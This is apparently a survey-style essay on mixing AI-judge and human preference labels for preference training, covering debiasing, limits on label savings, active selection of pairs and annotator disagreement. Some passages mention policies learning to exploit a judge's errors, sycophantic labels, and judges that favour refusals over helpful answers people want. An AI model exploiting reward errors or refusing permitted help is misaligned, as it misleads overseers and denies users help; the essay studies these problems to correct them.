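| Method | Qwen2.5-VL's labels | 20% random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
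| Label smoothing (conservative DPO) | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| Debiased DPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

All three older methods beat ordinary DPO when the errors were random but did worse than it on the real AI labels. That is what we would expect if the judge's errors follow a pattern. When Qwen2.5-VL and people disagreed, the model gave more weight to the artistic style in the prompt, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even when it missed part of the request. The comparison didn't include Chowdhury and colleagues' method, but that method also assumes random reversals.

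One result suggests that the AI labels don't account for all of the improvement. Pham and colleagues also tried debiasing with labels from CLIP, an older model that matches images to text. CLIP's labels agreed with people only about half the time, but debiasing with them still raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on FiFA to 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen2.5-VL's labels and well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Labels with chance-level agreement shouldn't add much information, so the larger targets or some other change in training probably explains part of that gain. In the other three settings, debiasing with CLIP did no better than human labels alone.

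Increasing the number of AI labels didn't help much either. With about 1,200 human labels fixed, the debiased score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the AI-labelled set grew from about 4,000 to 99,000 pairs. The pooled score peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69. Debiasing prevented the extra labels from doing harm, but the human labels still limited what the model could learn.

Pham and colleagues compared the final models without human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose images from the debiased version of SDXL over those from the version trained on 5,000 human labels, by about 57% to 30% on general preference and visual appeal, but PickScore rated the two versions almost equally. The debiased version may really be better, or Gemini may share some of Qwen2.5-VL's preferences.

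### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what debiasing can achieve when researchers use a judge to estimate a model's score. With unlimited AI labels, the best possible method makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the length example, ρ² is 0.38, so the factor is 1.62 and 500 labels become worth about 810.

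If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, the factor can't exceed 2. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. The judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ, which happens on 18% of questions, but in half of those cases the model was right and the judge was wrong. Each true verdict combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth at most 1.64 true verdicts used alone. If the judge were right 99% of the time, the limit would be nearly 10.

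The limit applies to methods that give unbiased estimates from binary verdicts, and Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for judges that give continuous scores. In their experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, factors above 2 were rare and occurred only when one of the best available models judged a much weaker one.

Even if a judge agrees with the true verdicts 85% of the time, its estimate of a model's score could be up to 15 points too high or too low. The error can differ between models, so two models' scores might have to differ by more than 30 points before the uncorrected judge is certain to rank them correctly.

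For preference labels, disagreement between people imposes another limit. Suppose a judge knows exactly what share of people would choose each response. It still can't predict which individuals will provide the labels, so some difference between its probabilities and the human labels is unavoidable. When the human share being estimated is near 50%, the formula above gives a maximum factor of

1 / (2 × (1 − agreement rate between two people))

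The factor exceeds 2 only if two random people agree on more than 75% of pairs. On HH-RLHF, where annotators agree about 63% of the time, even this perfect judge would make each human label worth only 1.35 labels. The limit exists because the developer has to use the human labels to check the judge. A developer who already knew that the judge was perfect could train on its labels alone.

### Does the limit apply to training?

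The limit applies only partly to training. For any fixed policy, the DPO loss is an average over pairs, so the same variance formula applies to estimates of it. But the factor of 2 depends on comparing the judge's accuracy with the evaluated model's, and neither accuracy is defined for preferences about tone or caution, which have no correct answer.

Training also doesn't require an unbiased estimate. A method with a small bias but much less random error can produce a better policy, and Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such methods. For example, if a developer has good reason to think that length is the judge's only bias, adjusting for length alone may need fewer human labels than correcting for every possible difference between the judge's labels and human labels.

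In Pham and colleagues' results on FiFA, 1,250 human labels with debiasing matched 5,000 human labels. That would be a factor of 4, which is above the limit, but the score may stop rising somewhere below 5,000 labels, as it appears to do on HPDv2. Training on 2,500 human labels would show whether the debiased model did better than a model trained on twice as many human labels.

Correcting AI labels is harder during training than in a one-time evaluation because the policy's responses change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold equally well for another. A policy late in training is in effect a different model from the one that wrote the responses that both humans and the AI labelled, so residuals from those responses contain little information about any AI labelling errors the policy has since learned to exploit.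 The developer would need to collect new human labels on the policy's current responses and estimate the bias again.

### Showing human labels to the judge

Human labels can also improve the AI labels before a model is trained on them. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign* for AI agents that use information from sources such as emails and calendars to send messages on a user's behalf. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses. Annotators chose the better response, marked whether each one leaked private information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their reasons.

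When the judge compares two new responses to a prompt, it also receives the two original responses and everything the annotators wrote about them. It is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance, since people may disagree or miss something. For example, if an annotator wrote that a colleague didn't need to know about a medical appointment, that note can help the judge assess a new message that mentions the appointment in different words.

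The annotations made judges agree more with each other and with people. Among four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average κ between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. Some of this increase was inevitable because the judges read the same notes. A more relevant test compared the judges with the researchers' own careful labels on 60 responses. When a judge saw annotations only for the other response to the same prompt, its average κ with those labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. The human annotators' majority vote had a κ of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions.

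Tamber and colleagues then trained three small models. In each case, the judge was an unchanging copy of the model before training, so the improvement couldn't come from a stronger judge. They compared this approach with a reward model trained on the human labels and with a rule that searches responses for listed private or required details. The table shows the share of responses that neither leaked private information nor omitted anything important:

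| Model | Before training | Text-matching rule | Reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Using the same untrained judge without the annotations made the policy worse. But the comparison with the reward model isn't entirely fair, because the reward model was trained only on the preferences and leak labels, not on the written explanations or omission labels. Policies trained with it left out important information in about 60% of responses. The judge's advantage may come from the extra information rather than from the method of showing it to the judge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also given the annotations when they graded the final responses, so the evaluation relied partly on the same guidance as the training reward.

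This method solves a different problem from debiasing. It applies human guidance to new responses as the policy changes, but only for prompts that people have annotated (with about 2.5 annotators per prompt on average), so it can't directly extend 500 human labels to 10,000 other prompts. Liu and colleagues used a version that can, in which their AI judges' prompt for each new pair included up to eight pairs retrieved from a set of trusted labels, with notes on what mattered in each.

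Neither form of prompting is guaranteed to remove the judge's bias, so a developer might still want to debias its labels. The human labels used for that step must not also appear in the judge's prompt. A judge that has seen the human label for a pair can copy it, and the residual on that pair will be close to zero even if the judge is still biased on the rest. Pham and colleagues give the same warning about training a judge on the human labels that will later correct it. Splitting only 500 human labels leaves fewer for each purpose, so the developer has to decide whether a better judge or a more precise correction matters more.

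## Which comparisons should people label?

Suppose a developer has AI labels for 10,000 preference pairs and can pay for human labels on 500 of them. If the AI labels agree with people's on 80% of pairs and the developer picks the 500 at random, about 400 of the human labels will only confirm the AI label. The developer would rather pay for labels on the pairs the AI got wrong, but doesn't know which those are.

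Comparisons that people don't label keep their AI labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), for example, trains with DPO on human labels for the selected pairs and on the AI judge's probabilities for the rest.

### Random, uncertain and disputed pairs

*Metric Match* (2026) notes that methods for correcting a judge's bias typically collect human labels on a random subset. Such a sample contains every kind of pair in roughly its true proportion, so debiased DPO can use it without weights, but it provides few labels for rare kinds of pair. If 2% of pairs contain a refusal, 500 random labels will include only about ten of them. An estimate of how often people prefer the refusal, based on ten labels, has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

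Another rule selects the pairs with the closest scores. In the version *CoAct* (2026) describes, these are the pairs with the smallest values of |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|. The reasoning in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs, so labeling one adds the most information. A developer with an AI judge can do the same by choosing the pairs for which the judge's preference probability is closest to 50%.

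Ranking pairs by the judge's uncertainty misses those on which the judge is confident but biased. Suppose people are evenly split between a refusal and a helpful answer, but the judge prefers the refusal with 95% probability. That pair goes to the bottom of the list despite the 45-point gap. A pair on which people and the judge are both at 50% goes to the top, although there is no gap to correct.

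Running a language-model judge again won't reveal its biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge from 2026 had a consistency rate of 99%, but only 65% of its verdicts held up in a test for sentiment bias.

People also disagree on near-ties, so one human label is weak evidence of which response is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, following the delta learning hypothesis. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based rule with random selection at equal budgets, in DPO on the policy's own new responses, and found random selection hard to beat.

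A developer can also run several AI judges and send people the pairs on which the judges disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested whether AI labels match human labels less often on such pairs, using 100 pairs of corrected sentences. Where people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time when three judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they split two to one. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, samples small enough that chance could explain the difference.

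Even if the difference is real, unanimous judges are wrong on more than a fifth of these pairs. If judges were unanimous on 80% of a dataset and had the error rates above, about two-thirds of the wrong labels would be on pairs that this rule never sends to people.

AI judges tend to miss the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes when every judge in a panel was the same model at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Using judges from different companies helps only partly, as Wedgwood and colleagues found with three judges.

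### Targeted human labels in training

Xu and colleagues compared targeted and random human labels by training policies on them. They had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's labels. They reversed the labels at the top of the ranking and used human labels for the next pairs. They repeated this for several rounds, counting each human-labelled pair several times and dropping AI-labelled pairs that looked doubtful.

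The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each policy's output better than that of the model before preference training. The targeted and random versions both used human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the summary pairs.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
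| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted version did best, but the choice of pairs wasn't the only difference. The random version added human labels to the AI ones, while in the targeted version the final reward model relabelled the entire dataset. When Xu and colleagues used targeting without repeating human labels or dropping doubtful pairs, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 75.8% after five rounds. It reached 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. Targeting therefore made almost no difference without the changes to how training used the labels.

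The 87.7% is surprisingly high. If HH-RLHF's annotators agree with each other only 63% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority label would match at most about 76% of individual labels, so the test labels were probably less noisy than the raw ones.

This method can also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favours refusals, the reward model learns to favour them too, so its scores agree with the biased labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some pairs on which the scores and labels agree, but these pairs make up less than 0.1% of the data.

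### How selection can unbalance a judge's errors

Choosing which pairs to label can also create bias, even when the AI judge is calibrated, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. A judge is calibrated if its errors average zero among pairs with the same predicted probability. That average depends on which pairs are included, so selecting only some of them can move it away from zero.

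Suppose half of a dataset consists of requests for explanations and half of quick questions, and that one response in each pair is longer:

| | Explanations | Quick questions |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the longer response | 70% | 50% |
| Judge's probability for the longer response | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's error | −10 points | +10 points |

Across the dataset, people choose the longer response 60% of the time, and the judge gives it a 60% probability, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. If a selection rule picks a set in which 80% of the pairs are quick questions, people would choose the longer response in 54% of those pairs, but the judge would still give it 60%. A reward model that can learn only about length, trained on the judge's labels for this set, would give the longer response a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, while human preferences support only 0.16.

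The same error occurs when people label the selected pairs. If 400 of the 500 human labels are on quick questions, the judge appears to overrate longer responses by 6 points. The judge's 60% on the full dataset is correct, so subtracting 6 points would make it wrong.

Weights can correct this if the developer knows each pair's chance of selection. In the example, a quick question had an 8% chance (400 of 5,000) and an explanation had a 2% chance (100 of 5,000). Counting each labelled quick question 12.5 times and each labelled explanation 50 times restores the original balance, so the errors cancel again. Weights can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so if a rule selects only the 500 least certain pairs, their labels are not a reliable guide to the other 9,500.

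*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids the problem by drawing pairs at random with unequal but known probabilities. These probabilities depend partly on the judge's predictions and the cost of each human label. The method is for comparing finished models, but sampling with known probabilities can also be used to estimate a judge's bias.

A standard result from survey sampling is that, if every label costs the same, the best plan samples each kind of pair at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its residuals. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 10% of everyday pairs, which make up 80% of the data, and on 40% of the rest, with errors equally common in both directions. With 500 labels, the best plan is to label 333 everyday pairs and 167 others, whereas random sampling would give about 400 and 100. The best plan estimates the judge's average error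 as precisely as about 556 random labels would.

This gain is small, which helps explain why random selection is hard to beat. The gain is larger when the errors are more concentrated. If the judge disagrees with people on 2% of pairs in nine-tenths of the data and on 50% in the remaining tenth, the 500 labels are as useful as about 870 chosen at random. But the developer has to know where the errors are before choosing the pairs.

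### Separating human preference from the judge's bias

Du and colleagues assume that a separate set of human labels already exists, and choose which pairs the AI judge should label rather than which pairs people should label. Their method still shows what makes a comparison informative when the judge is biased.

Like Bridge, the method treats the judge's score as the human score plus a deviation:

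human score = X · θ

judge's score = X · θ + W · a

X describes how the two responses differ, and θ measures how much people care about each difference. W describes the features that may sway the judge, and a measures how strongly they do. The aim is to learn θ, but the judge's labels depend on both θ and a.

Suppose human preference θ and the judge's bias a are single numbers. The judge's score is 4θ + 2a on one kind of pair and 2θ − 4a on another. The score depends more on θ for the first kind, so a rule that ignores the bias would put every label there. Those labels would measure only 4θ + 2a, which can be the same for a strong preference with no bias as for a weak preference with a large bias. Labeling both kinds gives two different equations, which are enough to work out θ and a.

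The amount that the judge's labels reveal about θ is

useful information = A − C² / D

A is the information about θ when the bias is known, D is the information about the bias when θ is known, and C measures how much the two overlap. If every label goes to the first kind of pair, the average information per label is 4 − 2²/1, which is zero. With two-thirds of the labels on the first kind and one-third on the second, it is 3 − (2/3)²/2, or about 2.8, the highest value for any mix. If the developer has as many human labels as AI labels, the best mix cuts the expected loss from errors in θ by more than half.

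The full method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), does this calculation for several features at once. It also prioritizes the parts of θ where an error would change the policy most.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 AI judges. They used 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 labels from the judge, and repeated the tests on 15 random splits of the data.

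Their main measure is regret, which is how much human reward a policy loses because the learned reward is wrong. Nobody knows the true human reward, so they substituted a reward fitted to a separate set of human labels from the same dataset, and they call the result "proxy" regret. They calculated the policies exactly from the learned rewards, without training any language models.

| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human labels |
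|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Standard optimal design (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same method without the bias adjustment, and 18.9% lower than that of the standard design. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did much worse than choosing at random, possibly because many near-ties are between similar responses, which reveal little about any feature.

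The practical benefit is less clear. NAOD predicted new human choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage also shrank as the number of AI labels grew. With 1,024 AI labels and at least 256 human ones, the standard design had slightly lower regret, but the difference was not significant.

The stated budgets also leave out the 8,575 pairs with both human and AI labels that Du and colleagues used to learn what kinds of bias the judge has. NAOD requires this information. They also used these pairs as the reference for proxy regret. A developer with only 500 human labels couldn't repeat the procedure in this form.

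In simulations with 960 human and 960 AI labels, NAOD did worse than the version without the adjustment when it had learned the judge's bias from only 240 earlier pairs, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920. In another simulation, leaving the judge's real bias out of the model made the loss about 40 times as large, while including one unnecessary kind of bias raised it by less than 10%. A developer who is unsure whether a judge has a particular bias should therefore usually allow for it.

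### Using human labels to find mistakes

Liu and colleagues looked for mistakes by comparing a reward model with human labels, without depending on its confidence. They used the following procedure to build the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, and repeated it for eight rounds:

1. People check and label a set of pairs. They can use search engines and language models, but make the final decision themselves.
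2. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
3. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieve similar pairs from a large unchecked pool. They take eight if the reward model chose the wrong response. If it gave the right response a probability p, they take 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs when p is 0.7 and one when p is 0.95.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Their combined verdicts go into the training data for the next round.

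In this procedure, a confident mistake leads to eight new pairs, whereas an uncertainty rule would have skipped it. AI judges, not people, label these pairs, so each human label guides many cheaper ones. However, the search finds only mistakes similar to those on human-labelled pairs. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the procedure probably searched less thoroughly for errors of taste.

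Liu and colleagues then relabelled the human-checked pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Annotation method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The full combination had the highest agreement, but the comparison is biased towards it because people had made the original labels with the help of AI tools, and the retrieved examples came from the same human-checked collection. A better test used separate human labels. The largest of the new reward models reached 81% agreement with them, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

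Running all eight rounds with and without human guidance gives the clearest evidence of what people contributed. Both versions started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Filtering the data raised it to 79.0 with human guidance and to 74.2 with only language models and a reward model. The researchers then reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added those pairs back, which raised the guided version to 83.0 but the unguided one only to 74.5. Human guidance was therefore especially useful for deciding which existing labels were backwards.

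Retrieved examples account for part of the gain. In a single-round test, adding them to the judges' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points, less than half the gain from having people filter the pairs.

Companies also use human labels to train a program that decides which items need human review. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for product images at the retailer Wayfair. The program sent 22% of images to people, and the system reached 82.8% accuracy, counting every human decision as correct. A simpler rule based on the models' confidence sent 20% and reached 82.0%. Whether an image is acceptable depends on written rules, so these results are little guide to preferences, where a model can be confident even though no written rule settles the answer.

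### Where human labels are worth most

Human labels are probably most useful on common kinds of pairs where the AI judge confidently disagrees with people. Developers need human labels to find out which kinds those are, so they should spend the first part of the labeling budget on random pairs. If 250 random labels show that the judge disagrees with people far more often on one common kind of request, the developer can use most of the next 250 labels on that kind, while still giving every other pair a known chance of being selected.

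Subjective questions are good candidates for human labeling because, in Liu and colleagues' comparison, unaided people outperformed AI alone by more on those pairs than on the others.

There is little direct evidence for this plan. Xu and colleagues changed the training method along with the choice of pairs, and Du and colleagues chose pairs for the judge. A cleaner experiment would have people label 500 random pairs in one version and 500 targeted pairs in another, train a policy for each version in the same way, and have new people compare the policies' outputs.

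Developers should also save some of the labeling budget until training is under way, because the policy may learn to exploit errors that the original pairs don't contain.

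## Is disagreement an error to remove or information to keep?

Developers who use human labels to correct AI labels assume that the human labels are right, or at least that their errors cancel out. But a person who disagrees with an AI judge, or with other people, may have misread a response or may want something different. Keeping every disagreement therefore leaves mistakes in the training data, but removing them all also discards real preferences.

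Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the right way to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one correct count and any other answer is noise. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience, so their disagreement carries information. Stricter instructions can raise agreement without making the labels better. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which coders following detailed rules agreed with each other but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

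Some labels may reflect no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls these "non-attitudes" and warns that an AI judge's agreement with them is meaningless.

### Finding labels that are probably wrong

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge estimate whether a human choice reflects a cognitive bias. In a famous example of such a bias, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

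The judge gives each human choice a probability D that it reflects a bias. The label's weight is then

w = σ( k · (θ − D) )

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. The reward model's loss becomes −log σ( w · (r⁺ − r⁻) ), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps nearly full weight.

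The main test used about 29,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a biased one. The "human" labels were simulated, with the biased answer preferred three times as often as the correct one. A model trained with the judge's weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. When every label had the same weight, accuracy fell below 2%.

The benefit depended on how often the judge identified the biased answer. The weights raised accuracy by over 80 points on the 21 kinds of bias where it did so more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most on the four where it did so less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 checked examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way. That step needs a correct answer, which doesn't exist when the question is how cautious a response should be.

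Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for bad labels by comparing them with a small trusted set. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on the trusted pairs would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_label

Each g is a gradient, which describes how a loss changes as the model's parameters change. One is for the trusted pairs and the other is for the label being examined. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted pairs. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

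Researchers altered 6.6% of the labels on 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to favour the longer response. In a separate test, they altered 4.2% to favour sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. Influence separated altered labels from the rest with a score of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance.

They then applied the length test to the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. Influence is therefore a good way to choose labels for rechecking, but reversing all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 right ones wrong.

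The result also depends on which pairs the developer trusts. In the length test, the better response in each trusted pair was short, so a label that favours a long response can look harmful even if the labeller wanted the extra detail. The developer does make this choice openly, however, and as few as 50 trusted pairs can be enough.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used neither a judge nor a trusted set. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1:

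P(observed label) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Here p is the policy's probability that the chosen response is better. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ ignores the label, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of labels that the policy strongly contradicts, and repeats.

They trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing some labels at random. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels, as scored by a reward model. The middle column gives results for Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which requires the share of reversed labels as an input.

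| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Correction for a known error rate | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as more labels were reversed, but this may not be because it detected them. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been reversed. It also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, perhaps because UltraFeedback already contains errors or because the method helps for some other reason.

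Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how accurately any method can tell whether a single label has been reversed. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and the true difference between the two responses' scores is d, even a method that knows d will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time. When 80% of people prefer the first response, that minimum is 20%. A label for the second response could be a mistake, or it could come from one of the 20% who prefer it.

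Errors that correlate with a feature are even harder to correct. In simulations of such errors, RW-DPO reduced the angle between the learned and true directions of preference only from 0.59 to 0.57 radians, while training on the correct labels gave an angle of 0.15 radians.

### When an AI decides which human labels count

If an AI judge decides which human labels to trust, removing the others can bias the remaining data toward the judge's own preferences. Suppose people choose between a refusal and a helpful answer on 1,000 pairs, and each type of response wins 500 times. A judge that always prefers the refusal marks 200 of the choices for the helpful answer as biased, and none of the choices for the refusal. After the developer drops those 200, refusals have won 500 of the remaining 800 pairs, or 62.5%.

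The developer may not notice, because every remaining label came from a person. The judge's agreement with the human labels has also risen from 50% to 62.5%, which looks like evidence that the filter removed mistakes. Asking several judges to vote isn't a reliable safeguard, because their agreement can come from a shared bias (*JABER*, 2026).

RW-DPO can cause the same problem without a separate judge. If a developer pools 10,000 AI labels with 500 human ones, the model mostly learns the AI judge's preferences in the first round of DPO. Human labels that contradict those preferences then look unreliable, so the method may reduce the weight of the labels that could correct the judge.

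A developer can check a filter by counting how often the discarded labels favoured refusals, longer responses or any other feature of interest. The developer can also have new people relabel a random sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the judge's verdict. If they mostly repeat the original choices, the filter is removing preferences.

### Teaching a judge how human ratings spread

A developer can also train a judge to predict the disagreement. Suppose five people rate a response 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the judge puts nearly all its probability on 4. The judge matches the average but does not capture the spread of the ratings.

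Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, adjust a judge's internal representation without changing the judge's own parameters. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Their method, HRS, changes this list at one layer:

h′ = h + α · V · a(x)

V contains a small number of directions, a(x) says how far to move along each one for item x, and α sets the overall strength. The judge's remaining layers then turn h′ into new probabilities for each rating. A small function calculates a(x) from h and the judge's original ratings. Training adjusts that function and V to predict individual people's ratings, using a score that is best on average when the predicted probabilities match the true spread. The judge then needs no human ratings for new responses. (The "residual" in the name is this internal correction, whereas in debiased DPO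 it is a difference in training loss.)

Lyu and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings. It is 0 when the two match and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. These are averages over 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge:

| Method | Distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | 0.565 |
| Best method that adjusts only the output probabilities | 0.377 |
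| HRS | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning the judge | 0.338 |
| Correction calculated from the same items' human ratings | 0.179 |

The method in the last row needs the answers in advance, so it can't be used in practice. Its result shows that a change at one layer can remove most of the mismatch, and that the hard part is predicting the right change for a new item. HRS trained 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for fine-tuning. But the simpler method of adjusting only the output probabilities achieved nearly nine-tenths of HRS's improvement.

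A distance of 0.352 is still large. It would result if people split evenly between two ratings and the judge gave one of them a 93% probability. Part of the distance is unavoidable when only a few people rate each item, since their ratings are a rough sample of what everyone thinks. The distance after steering was largest, at 0.546, on a benchmark of preferences between pieces of code.

HRS also made estimates of average human ratings more precise. On two benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues calculated these estimates from the judge's predictions and human labels for 10% of the items. With HRS, the estimates were as precise as if there had been 38% to 39% more human labels. The unadjusted judge helped little or made the estimates less precise. The 38% to 39% gain doesn't account for the human ratings used to train the correction, and a correction learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others.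 Lyu and colleagues tested HRS on evaluation, so its effect on a policy trained with the adjusted labels is unknown.

### Why people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one having a strong preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have more than one cause.

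| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
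| Refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken text and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts contributed to more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most come from individual preferences. People can notice the same mistake and differ on how much it matters, so even the last class isn't simply careless labelling.

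The exact shares are less certain because the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their classifications agreed only moderately, with a κ of about 0.59. Findeis and colleagues found that one response was more verbose in 96% of MultiPref pairs, so a careless choice could easily look like a preference about length.

### Reward models and judges hide the split

Many developers combine several people's labels into a majority label before training. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how they combine valid disagreements determines which interpretations the model can still learn from.

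Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score pairs of responses in much the same way whether annotators agree or disagree about them. On HelpSteer2, where people rate each response from 1 to 5, a reward model trained on combined scores placed the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify the pairs with strong disagreement. All the standard reward models did slightly worse than chance, including those trained on every individual label.

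The AI judge had the same problem. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73% of pairs where people agreed on a preference and 76% of pairs where they were strongly divided. When people were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Newer judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 lean more towards refusal than people do, so the choice of judge affects which people's preference is overridden.

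A reward model needs to predict more than one number per response to represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts an average reward and a variance, which measures how much people differ. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as normally distributed. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one below −1.5 or above 1.5 counts as a strong preference.

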